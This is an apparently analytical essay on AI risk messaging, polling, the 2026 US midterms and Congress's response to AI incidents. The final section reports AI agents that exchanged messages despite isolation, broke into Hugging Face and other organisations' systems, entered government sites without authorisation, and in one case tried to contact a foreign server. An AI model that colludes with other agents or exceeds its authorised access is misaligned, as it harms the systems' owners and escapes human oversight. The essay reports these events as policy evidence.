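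The public will sometimes act on very different issues from the ones officials write about. Environmental harm ranked first in the British index but hardly appeared in the American federal documents. This comparison is only suggestive, since it is between two different countries.

Reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People have seen wars and can picture how a weapon kills someone, but if they read only that humanity could end, they have to work out the steps themselves. The danger may be easier to believe when it is presented as a larger version of something familiar, as nuclear war was after Hiroshima.

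Social Change Lab has a stake in the subject. In its funding bid on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, it proposed to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could use, and to advise at least two advocacy organisations. Its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, and the lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, though they did not necessarily fund this trial. In the bid, the lab also planned tests in both the United States and Britain. We would have learned more about pressure on Congress from an American sample.

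It is hard to say which way these interests would bias the result, since a group that wants to help AI safety campaigners has no obvious reason to want their central warning to fail. A subtler problem is that any trial of this kind tests particular texts, and people with years of experience in climate campaigning may unintentionally write a more moving passage about the environment than about extinction. Using several texts for each harm, by different writers, would help with this, while registering the analysis in advance would not.

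Before it ran the trial, the organisation had also argued that concrete cases are powerful. An article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, as a rallying point for activists who forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020. Although his case became important to later campaigns, people can easily misremember a vivid case as the cause of a law that preceded it.

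In a separate test of messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues also found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people, while jobs and children had the most. The two tests disagree about jobs. Differences in wording, samples or measures could explain this, which is a good reason not to trust the details of either ranking.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction persuade poorly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect the danger to anything in their own lives. The third reason is close to Zucker's idea of an unobtrusive issue, but the first two would apply even to a well-publicised danger. A message test can show that extinction is unpersuasive without showing which explanation is correct. The difference matters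 because an incident with known victims could fix a lack of connection to daily life, but might make people look away if they are avoiding the thought of death.

This paper also comes from organizations with a practical purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote it with the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI risk, and the campaign agency Blue State.

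The best frame depends on what a communicator wants from the audience. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments, recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. The institute wants the public to understand how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public good, and such stories teach that poorly. They might still be effective at getting someone to demand a ban.

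### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some researchers who study surveillance and discrimination object to talk of extinction for a different reason. They fear it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. If attention is scarce, frightening stories about the future could draw it away from less dramatic concerns such as hiring software.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI that stressed catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then rated how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were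 much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

This is fairly strong evidence against crowding out in people's minds, at least shortly after they read a headline. It also shows that extinction messages make people worry about extinction. The British trial's low score for extinction doesn't conflict with this result, because that score measured willingness to act.

Surveys are a weak test for crowding out, however, because a respondent can tick "very concerned" for every item. A committee has limited hearing time and its staff can draft only so many bills, so work on extinction can displace work on hiring software. Schiff's data have a milder version of the same limitation. Ethics grew rapidly in Congress's messages while innovation held steady, but members can post on Twitter as often as they like. Researchers would have to look at hearing schedules and markups (the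 sessions in which committees amend bills) to find crowding out where it would matter most.

### Agreement, willingness and a committee's time

People can come to believe in a danger without doing anything about it. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, surveyed the audience and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

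People who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten who called themselves experts moved up, and two moved down. That fits the idea that a full explanation can persuade newcomers when a headline can't, but the evidence is weak. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write up the results. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected. Agreement was already at 93%, so this audience clearly didn't lack it. Even if the talk caused the whole shift, nobody measured whether it led anyone to write to Congress.

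Two other preregistered experiments, with 14,779 people, suggest that attitudes and behaviour can move separately. AI models talked with participants to change their opinions or to get them to act. The conversations raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour went together. The message that changes the most minds therefore might not be the best one for a campaigner seeking signatures.

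According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium in September 2026 that warnings of AI catastrophe had led them to use AI less or to stop. People are not very good at explaining their own habits, and some respondents may have been losing interest anyway. But if even half of them are right, the warnings changed what millions of people do. A person who stops using a chatbot has not asked a legislator for anything, so the warnings could have a large effect on the market and little on the political agenda.

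Political acts also vary widely in how much effort they take. PauseAI, an international campaign against extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes a minute and going to a march can take a day, so comparing these counts is a poor way to judge which issue mobilises people more. The more meaningful difference is that the petition concerned one project that local officials could refuse, and the project was dropped.

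Averages can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a message about electricity bills gets 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and then forget about it, while a message about extinction gets two in 100 to spend every weekend lobbying. A trial that counts signatures would rank the first message far ahead, though a legislator might hear more from the two lobbyists. Policy entrepreneurs, in Kingdon's sense, have always been a tiny minority, so a frame that bores most people can still recruit them. None of these trials followed people long enough to test whether this happens.

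The measures of legislators' attention also have limits. Posting a message on Twitter takes a member of Congress even less effort than introducing a bill, and a staff member can register for a webinar without the legislator knowing. Both are early signs of interest, well short of a place on the formal agenda. The Schiffs' experiment shows that raising ethics can get an office's initial interest, but it doesn't show what the office will do once it hears from a bill's opponents.

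Researchers could test more of the chain at once by randomly assigning congressional districts to campaigns about electricity bills, jobs or loss of control, then tracking the letters each office receives, the bills its member supports and the questions that member asks in hearings. The House's 435 districts would probably be enough to detect a change in letters, but might not be enough to detect a change in what committees take up. A few chairs and party leaders decide that, so a campaign that influenced every ordinary member but no chairs or leaders could look like a failure.

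## What voters say about AI, and what the 2026 US elections showed

An election is a harder test for a new issue such as AI than a message experiment, because voters weigh every issue at once, while people in the experiment read about one danger at a time. At the US midterms of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, voters approved about forty local measures against data centres, and several commentators concluded that the public had turned on the AI industry. Polls from the same autumn give that conclusion mixed support. The share of Americans who seemed to care a lot about AI ranged from 3% to about 80%, depending on the question.

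### Why polls on AI disagree

An agreement question asks whether people favour a statement or policy. A prompted importance question names an issue and asks how much it matters to them. An open question asks people to say in their own words which issue matters most. A person can favour slower AI, cheaper rent and better schools all at once, so agreement doesn't show which of these matters most to them. An open question usually records one answer, so an issue generally has to come to mind first to be counted. Open questions are therefore the best guide to salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone relative to other issues.

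Agreement questions show high concern about AI, as they did years ago. In September 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Three years earlier, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. A think tank that favours caution was behind the 2023 survey, which also used different wording, so the apparent fall from 72% to 64% means little. But large majorities evidently wanted caution in 2023, and Congress enacted no oversight of frontier AI in the next three years.

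The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. The poll had no "about right" option for people who were happy with the current pace.

Many people also hold conflicting views about AI. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development altogether. A senator could therefore cite the poll to support or oppose an audit law.

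The AP-NORC poll has the most encouraging result for safety advocates. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. So when people rate the two concerns separately, they rate keeping control of AI about as highly as protecting jobs, even though hardly anyone has experienced a loss of control. But hardly anyone opposes human control of AI, and the question doesn't include any trade-offs.

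AI does less well when pollsters ask voters how much it matters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues, and AI came eleventh, just ahead of the environment. Of these voters, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, 68% for healthcare and 54% for energy policy. An October AP-NORC poll asked what the next Congress should treat as a high priority. About eight in ten voters chose lowering living costs, and about four in ten chose new AI laws, roughly the same share as chose investigating the Trump administration, according to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

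The most quoted figure of the election comes from an NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. More voters cited other issues. In exit poll results from CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living.

Open questions give the lowest figures for AI. In a Pew survey that asked one, the economy came first and government ethics came second with only 9%, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. A sceptical commenter cited what looks like a fuller list from the same survey in response to Herd (2026), *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a post urging people worried about AI to help elect a president who shares their concern. The commenter wrote that about a third of voters name the economy,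 9% the way government is run, 7% immigration and 4% foreign policy, and that AI "isn't on the scoreboard". This summary is second-hand, but other results are consistent with it. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

Herd conceded the point about salience but argued that the list is so fragmented that AI could reach immigration's level with a small gain. I think this argument is right but limited. Immigration gets only 7% on the open question, yet 59% of voters in Pew's other survey called it very important to their vote, and it is not a marginal issue in American politics. A low score on an open question shows that few people put AI first, but many may still take it into account.

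Answers to open questions can also change quickly. In Gallup's long-running survey, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and fewer than 1% did in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, though, and AI has caused nothing comparable so far.

Congressional staff seem to have formed much the same view of voters' priorities as voters' answers to open questions suggest. In a spring 2026 survey of senior staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% expected inflation to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be. Staff help decide what a member spends time on, so their impression of the public may matter as much for agenda-setting as the public's actual views. They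 answered several months before the election, and many may have changed their minds since.

### One exit poll question, two issues

The NBC question combines a tangible issue, data centres in specific places, with a much more diffuse one, since "AI" could mean anything from students cheating to human extinction. If voters said yes whenever either subject mattered to them, the 56% could consist of 50% who cared about data centres and another 6% who cared only about AI in general, or the reverse.

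Accounts differ even on the question's wording. MeriTalk and Crowell & Moring say it asked about AI and data centres, whereas Reason says it asked about "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports a similar result, also uses the latter phrase. If voters heard "AI data centers", the question measured opinion about the buildings and is even weaker evidence of opinion about safety.

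Sampling error is a small problem by comparison. The polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for the Associated Press and other outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). News organisations often share election surveys, so similar figures from two broadcasters may well come from the same interviews.

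Two surveys do separate the issues. Pew asked about AI in one question and about leaders who support local data centres in another. A group of survey researchers also asked 1,000 adults in August whether they opposed a data centre in their community, and reported the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The table compares the answers by party. (For Pew, "Republicans" and "Democrats" are voters who support each party's candidates.)

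| Answer | All | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (NBC) | 56% | 39% | 65% | 26 |
| AI is very important to my vote (Pew) | 44% | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| I dislike leaders who support data centres near me (Pew) | 61% | 44% | 75% | 31 |
| I oppose a data centre in my community (August survey) | 65% | 52% | 76% | 24 |

All four answers divide the parties in much the same way, so we can't use the party split in the exit poll to work out which subject voters had in mind. The difference between Pew's 61% and 44% also doesn't prove that data centres matter more than AI, because one question was about what people dislike and the other was about what is important to them.

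The August survey provides better evidence because it asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI and the industry in 13%, and utility costs in 10%. If nobody gave more than one reason, complaints about local or environmental effects outnumbered distrust by about four to one. One respondent in the distrustful group wanted AI "proven safe" before any large-scale deployment, which is close to what safety advocates say.

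The low figure for utility costs is surprising, because Reason treats higher electricity prices as voters' main worry about data centres, and members of Congress mostly talk about utility bills. People who gave their reasons unprompted were nearly three times as likely to mention the environment, including data centres' water use, as they were to mention utility costs.

Voters' views on the two issues are partly linked. According to CBS News, those who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Some people may dislike data centres because they distrust AI. A fight over a building site could also be what first makes someone think badly of AI.

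### Forty-one local votes

Reason counts 41 data centre measures on local ballots and reports that opponents of data centres won 39. The survey researchers count 40 wins out of 41. Most of the measures proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. They included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio, which presumably covers only one community. One measure, in Kansas, prohibited a type of battery storage.

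Agreement polls would have predicted this near-sweep. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near them, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. A pre-election poll in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) put opposition at 72%. Measures were also most likely to appear where opponents had already organised, which made a near-sweep even more likely.

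A ballot measure also doesn't require the issue to be salient. Voters answer one yes-or-no question when they are already in the polling booth, perhaps because of the price of food. Data centres didn't have to compete with the economy for attention on the ballot, as they would have to in a legislature.

Supporters of frontier oversight have no comparable route in most places. A town can refuse planning permission for a building, but it has no practical way to audit a model that a company trains in another state. The 41 votes therefore show how well an AI issue can do when it is local, has a simple remedy and is within voters' power to decide, but they don't show which of these features explains the results.

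### Candidates who ran on AI

Several candidates who made data centres central to their campaigns won. CBS News names Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas. William Lawrence, who won in Michigan, also made data centres central to his campaign. However, Democrats did very well in general, and many who said little about data centres also won.

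The better comparison is between Democrats who stressed the issue and Democrats who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centres, cites an analysis on X that found Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse. Campaign operatives in both parties had also told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them no longer set anyone apart. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more likely to try the message. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare each candidate's result with their party's usual result in the same district.

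There is some evidence on the other side. Among people in the August survey who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But President Trump had defended data centres loudly, so voters turning away from him for other reasons may have come to oppose them. In a poll for Climate Power, battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power campaigns on energy and wants Democrats to take up the issue, so its figure warrants some caution.

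Neither party has a similar advantage on AI as a whole. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. Data centres may be turning into a Democratic issue, while AI safety is still not associated with either party.

Far fewer candidates put frontier safety at the centre of a campaign. Abdul El-Sayed probably came closest among statewide winners. He won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence and for an independent regulator with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. His programme also included public ownership of AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, so his supporters could as easily have been voting against big business as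 for safety.

Safety advocates watched two other contests closely. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier models, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan and made AI regulation central to his campaign. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat in San Francisco in November.

We can conclude very little from one win and one defeat. Both districts are overwhelmingly Democratic, so neither result shows how swing voters would respond to a safety platform. Wiener was already well known in the city for his work on housing and could have won without an AI policy. Bores faced other strong Democrats and heavy spending, and voters who chose someone else did not necessarily reject his views on AI. The campaigns do show that a candidate can raise money and get national coverage by specialising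 in AI regulation, which may attract more politicians to the subject.

### Money for and against regulation

Much of the outside money came through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the best known on the industry side, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and made Bores its first target. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up an opposing network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

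Super PACs with AI backing spent millions of dollars both for and against Bores, according to NOTUS, so his defeat is poor evidence that industry money can decide a race. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that in the general election, well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories.

Winning seats is only one purpose of this spending. If a group spends millions against one state legislator, other legislators may decide to avoid the subject, and a list of races won and lost would not show that effect. Crenson thought that US Steel's reputation had a similar effect in Gary. The November results probably weakened the threat, since members of Congress could see opponents of the industry winning. But this is hard to measure, and a member who fears a primary will pay more attention to what happened to Bores than to those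 results.

Supporters of a halt to frontier development have started smaller campaigns of their own. According to the Associated Press, a group called Irreplaceable launched one in early December, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, with a seven-figure budget. That is less than a tenth of what Leading the Future started with.

### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

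Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027, while Trump remains president until January 2029. He can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A majority can hold hearings, open investigations and choose which bills a committee works on without the president's approval. The election therefore did more to change who controls the formal agenda than to make an AI law likely.

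In its main account of how Democrats won, CBS News (2026) points to the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement, the war with Iran and Trump himself, and doesn't mention AI. Voters unhappy about their finances had plenty of reasons to vote against the party in power, so it would be a mistake to call the result a mandate for AI safety.

Some winners have still said the election was about AI. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" in his victory speech. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the new majority to begin with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressives, replied "Yes!" Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Texas Republican, wants to "beat China to the punch" on AI investment. Trump has said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

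## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed the legislative agenda

Before the election, AI systems had broken into the computers of several organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. Warnings that people could lose control of AI had rested mostly on arguments and laboratory tests, so these break-ins help show whether events can make that danger tangible. Congress responded with letters, a Senate investigation, a hearing and three bills on rogue AI agents. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software and the internet with little supervision.) Some of this response would probably have happened without the break-ins, and much of it concerned hacking, which Congress was already used to discussing.

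### Events and responses from April to November

The first event was only an announcement by Anthropic, which on 7 April presented a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said had found thousands of serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Thirty-five House members from both parties asked the White House's cyber office on 13 May to prepare for a surge in such discoveries, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. They wanted a plan for checking reports of flaws, deciding which to fix first and keeping the most dangerous details secret.

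On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for developers, announced a break-in and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the attack had come from its own internal testing, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Greg Casar and other House Democrats. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

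The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their review of the Hugging Face case on 26 August. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack. Ten House members cited the review and disclosures by Anthropic and Meta in September, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

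The rows of this timeline follow the calendar, so a response beside an event was not necessarily a response to it.

| Event | Legislative response |
|---|---|
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview's results | 13 May: 35 House members ask for a plan to handle software flaws found by AI |
| 16–21 July: Hugging Face reports a break-in, and OpenAI acknowledges responsibility | Late July: Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
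| 30 July: Anthropic discloses three break-ins | 3 August: the House Homeland Security Committee asks OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. 10 August: House Democrats write to both companies and ask the Speaker for hearings |
| 26 August: METR and Redwood publish their review | 3 September: Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| Early September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and warns of human extinction | Second week of September: news of Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI. 15 September: ten House members ask their leaders to advance AI legislation |
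| By the end of September: reports that OpenAI agents had entered an Australian government health portal in June and targeted US agencies | 2 October: deadline that three House Democrats set for five AI companies to report incidents. 30 September: Senate hearing on rogue AI. 1 October: AI Agent Accountability Act. 7 October: draft CLAIM Act |
| October: AI uncovers old, serious flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites | 17 November: senators ask a White House task force for a national cyber defence effort |

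Many of the early responses were requests for information. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's test "reckless", according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The three House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in writing for a full inventory of unauthorised attempts by AI agents to get into outside systems, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet in *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*.

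### Harm, cause and prepared groups

The Mythos announcement harmed nobody, but it could still count as a focusing event, because Birkland's definition also covers events that reveal the possibility of greater harm in the future. The model alarmed some of the people who saw it work, including Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. At a closed demonstration he attended, Mythos found a flaw in a banking system and withdrew money from accounts. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said, according to The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026).

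A demonstration may therefore make a danger feel real to a few legislators before it harms anyone. In August, Garbarino's committee was the only one that had formally asked OpenAI for a briefing on the breach, The Next Web reported. He might well have asked without a demonstration, since his committee deals with cyberattacks.

The July breach was sudden and harmful, but the harm was hard for most people to feel. The victim was a technology company, and no member of the public is known to have been hurt or to have lost savings. Legislators talked about possible attacks on more familiar victims. At the September hearing, Hawley talked about agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. Casar and his colleagues also mentioned hospitals and banks, and the ten House members wrote about critical infrastructure and the financial system. The known attacks had done none of this,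 so although the breach gave people a real example, they still had to imagine the harm that would affect them most.

The cause was clearer because OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. A May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, shows how much that matters. The registry had to stop accepting new users for a time. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Until that link was made, nobody could cite the attack as evidence that AI agents were dangerous. The Australian case also happened in June but did not enter the debate in Congress until months later.

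An AI incident may become a political event only when a company or an investigator discloses who was behind it, whereas an earthquake is public as soon as it happens. Developers therefore have some influence over whether and when focusing events occur. The ten House members objected to relying on what they called "self-selected public reporting". They noted that OpenAI itself had been unaware of the Hugging Face attack for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

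Even after disclosure, the extent of the harm can be unclear. According to Cumhuriyet, the House Democrats wrote in their letter that agents had gained unauthorised access to websites of the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department. Dickinson Wright refers to attempted hacks of the first two, and a failed attempt is much easier to dismiss than a successful one.

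Safety advocates were ready to use the incidents. On 11 May, while the White House was still working out what Mythos meant for national security, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed mandatory government reviews of frontier models, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. On 16 September, the group joined a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition's main demand resembled the one in May, but it now had stronger evidence and cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents".

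The network security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox backed the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had also signed the coalition's letter, backed it too, so the act's supporters overlap with the coalition.

Of the five witnesses at the 30 September hearing pictured in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), three came from organisations that study advanced AI and its risks: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. One was a law professor, and only one worked for a cybersecurity company, Dragos, even though cybersecurity is a better established field than AI safety. This was a single hearing, and the senator who chaired it had already taken an interest in frontier AI, but safety researchers clearly had access to Congress when the subject came up.

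### Hacking or loss of control

The three bills on rogue agents mostly treat them as a hacking problem. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

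The CLAIM Act would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it only as a draft (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Crowell & Moring describes it more narrowly, as a way to sue over hacking incidents.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. Companies would keep a list of the agents on their systems and a tamper-proof log of what each one did. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push new federal contractors to meet them.

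This bill might not have prevented the July breach, because it concentrates on how organisations deploy agents and the breach began in a developer's own tests. The Hawley–Murphy bill is more relevant because it covers developers, but it would rely heavily on penalties after damage. A company can pay for a hospital's crashed computers but not for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the prospect of damages is a weak restraint on the risk that safety advocates worry about most. A hacking law would also not cover a model that deceived its human supervisors without breaking into anything.

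Hawley chose this narrower focus deliberately. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he wanted to discuss companies' responsibility "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". Yet he also had a broader bill from before the incidents, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Senator Richard Blumenthal promoted that bill at the same hearing.

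Cybersecurity was already the main subject in May, so the order of events doesn't suggest that the incidents narrowed attention from loss of control to cybersecurity. The 35 House members were worried that people, including China's hackers, would use AI to find flaws. After July, more legislators worried about what AI systems would do by themselves. Casar and his colleagues called the break-ins a possible "canary in the coal mine", and Senator Bernie Sanders told AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*.

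The kill switch bill and the Sanders–Casar ban also address loss of control directly. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, would require developers to report loss of control over agents and AI that improves itself unsafely. Legislators therefore discussed a broader range of issues, but the bills written specifically about rogue agents dealt mainly with hacking and network security.

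By mid-November, some senators were again concentrating on cyber defence. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they gave the head of the White House task force on superintelligence four reasons for urgency: the PHP flaws, unauthorised agents in bank customers' accounts, data breaches in Japan, and a Chinese model that had tried to contact a server in China. They asked for better tools to find flaws and quicker ways to fix them. Only some of the four reasons concern AI acting beyond human control, and faster patches would not make a frontier model easier to control.

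Cybersecurity also seems to attract support from both parties more easily than oversight of AI developers does. A Republican, Bob Latta of Ohio, and a Democrat, Doris Matsui of California, led the 35 members who wrote in May. Matsui also helped lead the August letter to OpenAI about how it controls its agents, but all 29 signatories were Democrats, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The letter of 15 September had ten signatories, three of them Republicans. A few letters can't prove much, since members often approach their friends first. Still, a Republican who wants to beat China can support fixing software flaws without asking any American company to slow down, but would find oversight of developers harder to support.

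The hearing on 30 September, which was about one kind of attack, shows how readily politicians fit a new event to a concern they already have. Republicans Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, raised fraud and harm to children, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

### Whether Congress would have acted anyway

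Legislators can cite an event to promote proposals they planned long before it. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, dates from September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act from June 2026, so the July breach inspired neither. The AI Kill Switch Act came after OpenAI's admission, but only by days, which suggests that its sponsors were already working on the idea. This fits Kingdon's account, in which an event helps the proposals that are ready.

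The federal government had been paying attention to frontier models since the spring. The May letter published by Rep. Bob Latta cites an April news report that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had warned bank chiefs about the risks of Anthropic's model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a national security concern. The company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department fully lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) recounts. The government had thus used existing powers to take two of the world's most capable models offline a month before the Hugging Face breach.

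The approaching election, with every House seat on the ballot, gave politicians another reason to talk about AI, but it doesn't explain all of their interest. Hawley and Murphy had both won six-year terms in 2024, so neither faced voters in 2026. Legislators also stayed interested after the vote. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. They cited the July breach and Anthropic's disclosure, and named loss of control as one of the dangers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

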